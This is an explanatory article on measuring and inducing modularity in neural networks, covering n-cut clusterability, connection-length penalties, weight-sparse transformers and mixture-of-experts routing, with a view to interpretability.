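In an invented network with inputs a and c and outputs b and d, the links a–b and c–d have a strength of 4, and a–d and c–b have a strength of 1. If we group a with b and c with d, links with a total strength of 2 leave each group. The strengths of each neuron's links add up to 5, so each group has a volume of 10, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If all four links had a strength of 2.5, the n-cut would be 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of it, which is 20 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

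Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used a standard algorithm that finds a good one. They then compared the result with two baselines. The first is an untrained network, which shows whether training made the network more clusterable. The second is the trained network with the weights in each layer randomly shuffled, because a few large weights among many small ones can produce clusters by chance.

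### What the searches found

Much of the detail comes from an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 work superseded. The researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers, then pruned them by removing 90 per cent of the weights. They trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table shows the average n-cut for four groups, with each row averaged over ten networks.

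| Training images | Dropout | Trained network | Shuffled weights | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

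The differences are statistically clear in most rows, but small. In the most clusterable networks, about 43 per cent of a typical group's link strength led out of the group, compared with 50 per cent after shuffling. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, which means about 60 per cent of link strength led out. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

Filan and colleagues also tested larger networks. Each of six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, was more clusterable than nearly all of its shuffles. Mid-sized networks trained on small photographs usually were not, unless training included both dropout and pruning. The results also depended on the number of groups. With only two groups, none of the small networks trained on digits or clothing was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles.

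### A cluster need not have a job

The n-cut depends only on weights, so it measures a network's structure, not its function. A network can be clusterable even when it has only memorised noise. The 2020 researchers trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. Each of the ten networks that succeeded was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing without dropout. With 60,000 random images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles.

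Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns, even if there is nothing meaningful to learn. In a network that has memorised noise, it is hard to name any job for a cluster beyond remembering some of the images.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested function more directly. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 equally large random sets of neurons from the same layer. They counted a piece as important if switching it off reduced accuracy more than switching off the random sets did, and as coherent if its neurons responded to related features. To test coherence, they generated an image that excited the whole piece as strongly as possible and checked whether switching the piece off affected some classes of object more than others.

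Important pieces turned up in the tests more often than chance would predict, but the typical piece was often no more important than random neurons. In one type of network trained on small photographs, the typical piece was less important than random neurons under all four clustering methods. A single image could usually excite a piece more strongly than it could excite random neurons, but the pieces almost never specialised in particular classes. Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to find groups that deserve closer study. The tests don't identify what a group does or how groups relate to one another, so they give no information about the format of an interface.

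The 2020 paper came closer to locating interfaces by damaging two groups at once. If damage to an earlier group stopped mattering once a later group was damaged too, the researchers inferred that the earlier group sent its information through the later one. The resulting map of which groups communicate may contain false links, because the same pattern could appear if the answer required the output of both groups and neither sent anything to the other.

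### Penalising long connections

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, developers can reward stronger ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took the idea from brains, where long connections use more energy and space. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and minimised

prediction error + λ × Σ d · |w|

Here w is the weight of a connection and d is its length, so a connection of length 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum. A similar penalty applies to the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The method also occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections. A swap moves the neurons' weights along with them, so the network still computes the same function.

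The results on small mathematical tasks are easy to read from a drawing of the network. One network had to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, and it split into two separate parts. Another had to compute

y = √((x_1 − x_2)² + (x_3 − x_4)²)

In one of its layers, only a single neuron stayed active, and its activation closely followed the sum under the root. This matches the best case of the interface argument, in which one number with a plain meaning passes between two steps.

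The penalty raised the error on this formula about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, which is still small. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits and stayed at 100 per cent on three other classification tasks.

But separate parts don't always perform separate steps. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules that all worked on the same sum. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Each module may have contributed partial evidence that the last layer had to add up. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to a majority vote, but two voters out of three would normally still give a majority. Either way, reading one module's output would not reveal an intermediate result.

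#### Modules that steer

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions from rewards. The network moved an agent around a small grid, either to a goal past moving obstacles or to the correct one of two keys. The researchers also automated the search for modules with an algorithm that looks for groups of neurons with few outside connections and favours groupings that match which neurons tend to be active together.

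The modules it found corresponded to directions of movement. To check this, the researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. In the obstacle tasks, the agent succeeded less often with a module disabled, but the proportion of its actions that ended in failure didn't rise, so the remaining modules evidently still worked.

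By the point where modules appeared, success had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent on the two obstacle tasks, and by 0.8 per cent on the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer on average. The method also exposed a fault in a network that played the video game Pong. The sparse network kept strong connections to the opponent's position because this opponent simply followed the ball, so the network would do badly against any other opponent. The researchers retrained it without that input, and it performed almost as well.

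This setting favoured readable modules because the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons and their inputs were coordinates that people had already named. A module that connects the left–right coordinate of the goal to the left and right actions is easy to label. A network that takes pixels or text as input lacks such named coordinates. Soligo and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept.

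### Rewarding clusters directly

Filan and colleagues also tried to train for a low n-cut. They added a penalty based on quantities called eigenvalues, which are small when a graph is easy to divide. They tested it on small networks that recognised shrunken images of digits, with these results for 12 groups:

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
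| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the loss of accuracy was small, as they say, but the penalised networks were less clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves. The penalty had probably made the weights more uneven, which lowers the n-cut however the weights are arranged. With pruning, the arrangement of the weights did improve, but accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points.

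Filan and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation and changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, weakened the links between neurons with different tags and strengthened the rest, then trained the network as usual. This made simple networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks, which are the usual type for images.

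Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in pre-trained models were highly entangled. They added a "clusterability loss" that discourages interaction between clusters, and reported that it made models more modular, with smaller circuits that didn't overlap. Another abstract of the paper, on the website of MATS, a research training programme, lists experiments on image classifiers and on language models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. It also reports smaller circuits, but adds that the clustered models showed no more task specialisation than before, which would suggest that the loss separated the clusters without making their functions clearer.

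Networks can be trained to be modular with little loss of accuracy. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 83.7 per cent for its method across five convolutional networks and three datasets, compared with 83.9 per cent for standard training and 63.0 per cent for an earlier modular method. Training with its method took 33 per cent longer than standard training. But the method is meant to let engineers reuse modules in new networks, which they can do without understanding them.

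### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of the connections instead of sorting them into groups. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

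They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

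The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it contains a readable interface. At the opening mark, an early layer produces two values: one is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network, so those components may also affect other behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across ordinary code.

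#### A format that changes with length

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. To use invented numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than one bracket among 10.

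Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make the model add a bracket to a simple list by placing an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so it wasn't specific to sparse training.

This is an impressive success for circuit analysis, but it counts against the simplest form of the interface argument. The value that passes between the two heads has no fixed meaning: the same number can stand for one bracket or two, depending on the length of the text. The researchers could interpret it only because they had worked out how the first head computed it.

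#### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. On more complex tasks, some nodes still had several meanings.

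They therefore tried to use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one, training the two with "bridges" that translate between their states at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit in another task, meant to make the dense model write a colon, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from two chosen examples.

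*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the same kind of model one weight at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can contribute differently to each of many circuits, so explaining individual weights doesn't by itself divide a network into modules.

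### Routing between experts

Some large language models already have separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several feed-forward networks, called experts, sit side by side. A small router chooses a few of them for each token:

output = Σ g_i · E_i(h), summed over the chosen experts

Here h is the token's state, E_i(h) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight the router gives that output. If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, there are 28 possible pairs. Anyone who runs the model can record the router's choice exactly, without a probe or lens.

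A record such as "experts 3 and 7" shows which experts ran, but not what they did. To justify a name for expert 3, researchers would have to show that the tokens it receives share some property and that removing it harms the matching ability more than other abilities. Training doesn't name the experts, and developers often add a loss term that spreads tokens evenly among them. An expert on a rare subject would then have to process unrelated tokens as well. The experts also receive and produce ordinary hidden vectors, so the routing record leaves out most of the state between stages.

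Gao and colleagues classify these models as dense because almost all the weights inside the experts are nonzero. They still think routing could help with interpretability. Each token uses only some of the parameters, which may reduce the pressure to pack several computations into the same parameters. They suggest combining experts with sparse weights.

### Building up or splitting apart

Even if a penalty divided a large network cleanly, someone would still have to interpret the parts. Splitting a network of 10 billion parameters into 100 equal clusters would leave 100 unexplained networks of 100 million parameters each, plus the messages between them. Building a system from small modules that people already understand leaves much less to explain.

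That advantage lasts only if each module keeps performing the step it is named for. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained together can end up performing one another's steps. Developers could freeze each module once they understand it, but they would lose any accuracy gained by adjusting the modules to one another. They would also need a list of the task's steps, which nobody has for most of what a language model does.

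Penalties work with ordinary training and need no list of steps. They would save analysts much effort if separating the parts also made them simpler and kept the messages between them short, as in the network that passed on a single number. The evidence that it does comes mostly from tiny networks. In larger ones, Golechha and colleagues report smaller circuits, but the MATS version of their abstract suggests that the clusters' functions became no easier to name.

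### A test with a known message

Filan and colleagues built a task that would suit a direct test of the interface argument. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could process the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. Networks trained on this task were more clusterable, relative to copies with shuffled weights, than networks trained on pairs of identical digits, though their n-cuts were no lower.

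If one cluster handles the left half of the image, its output should carry the left digit. To test this, researchers could run the network on an image of 3 and 5, whose answer is 8, and replace that cluster's output with its output from an image with a 6 on the left. The answer should become 1, the last digit of 6 + 5. This should work for any right-hand digit and any handwriting. If it worked only when both images had the same right-hand digit, the format of the cluster's output would depend on that digit. Researchers could also copy the output of an equal number of random neurons to check whether the cluster's boundary matters.

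The same test would be far more informative on a language model. Researchers would choose the boundaries automatically, learn the format from one collection of texts, and predict the effects of edits on a very different one. They would repeat this over several training runs, because if the format changed completely with each run, they would have to learn it again for every new model. A matched control without the modularity penalty would show how much the penalty reduces accuracy. If the predictions held up, researchers could explain a large share of a model's computation with a few formats. If edits kept having different effects in different contexts, even at the cleanest boundaries, researchers would have to trace how each message was produced, and finding the interfaces would save them little work.
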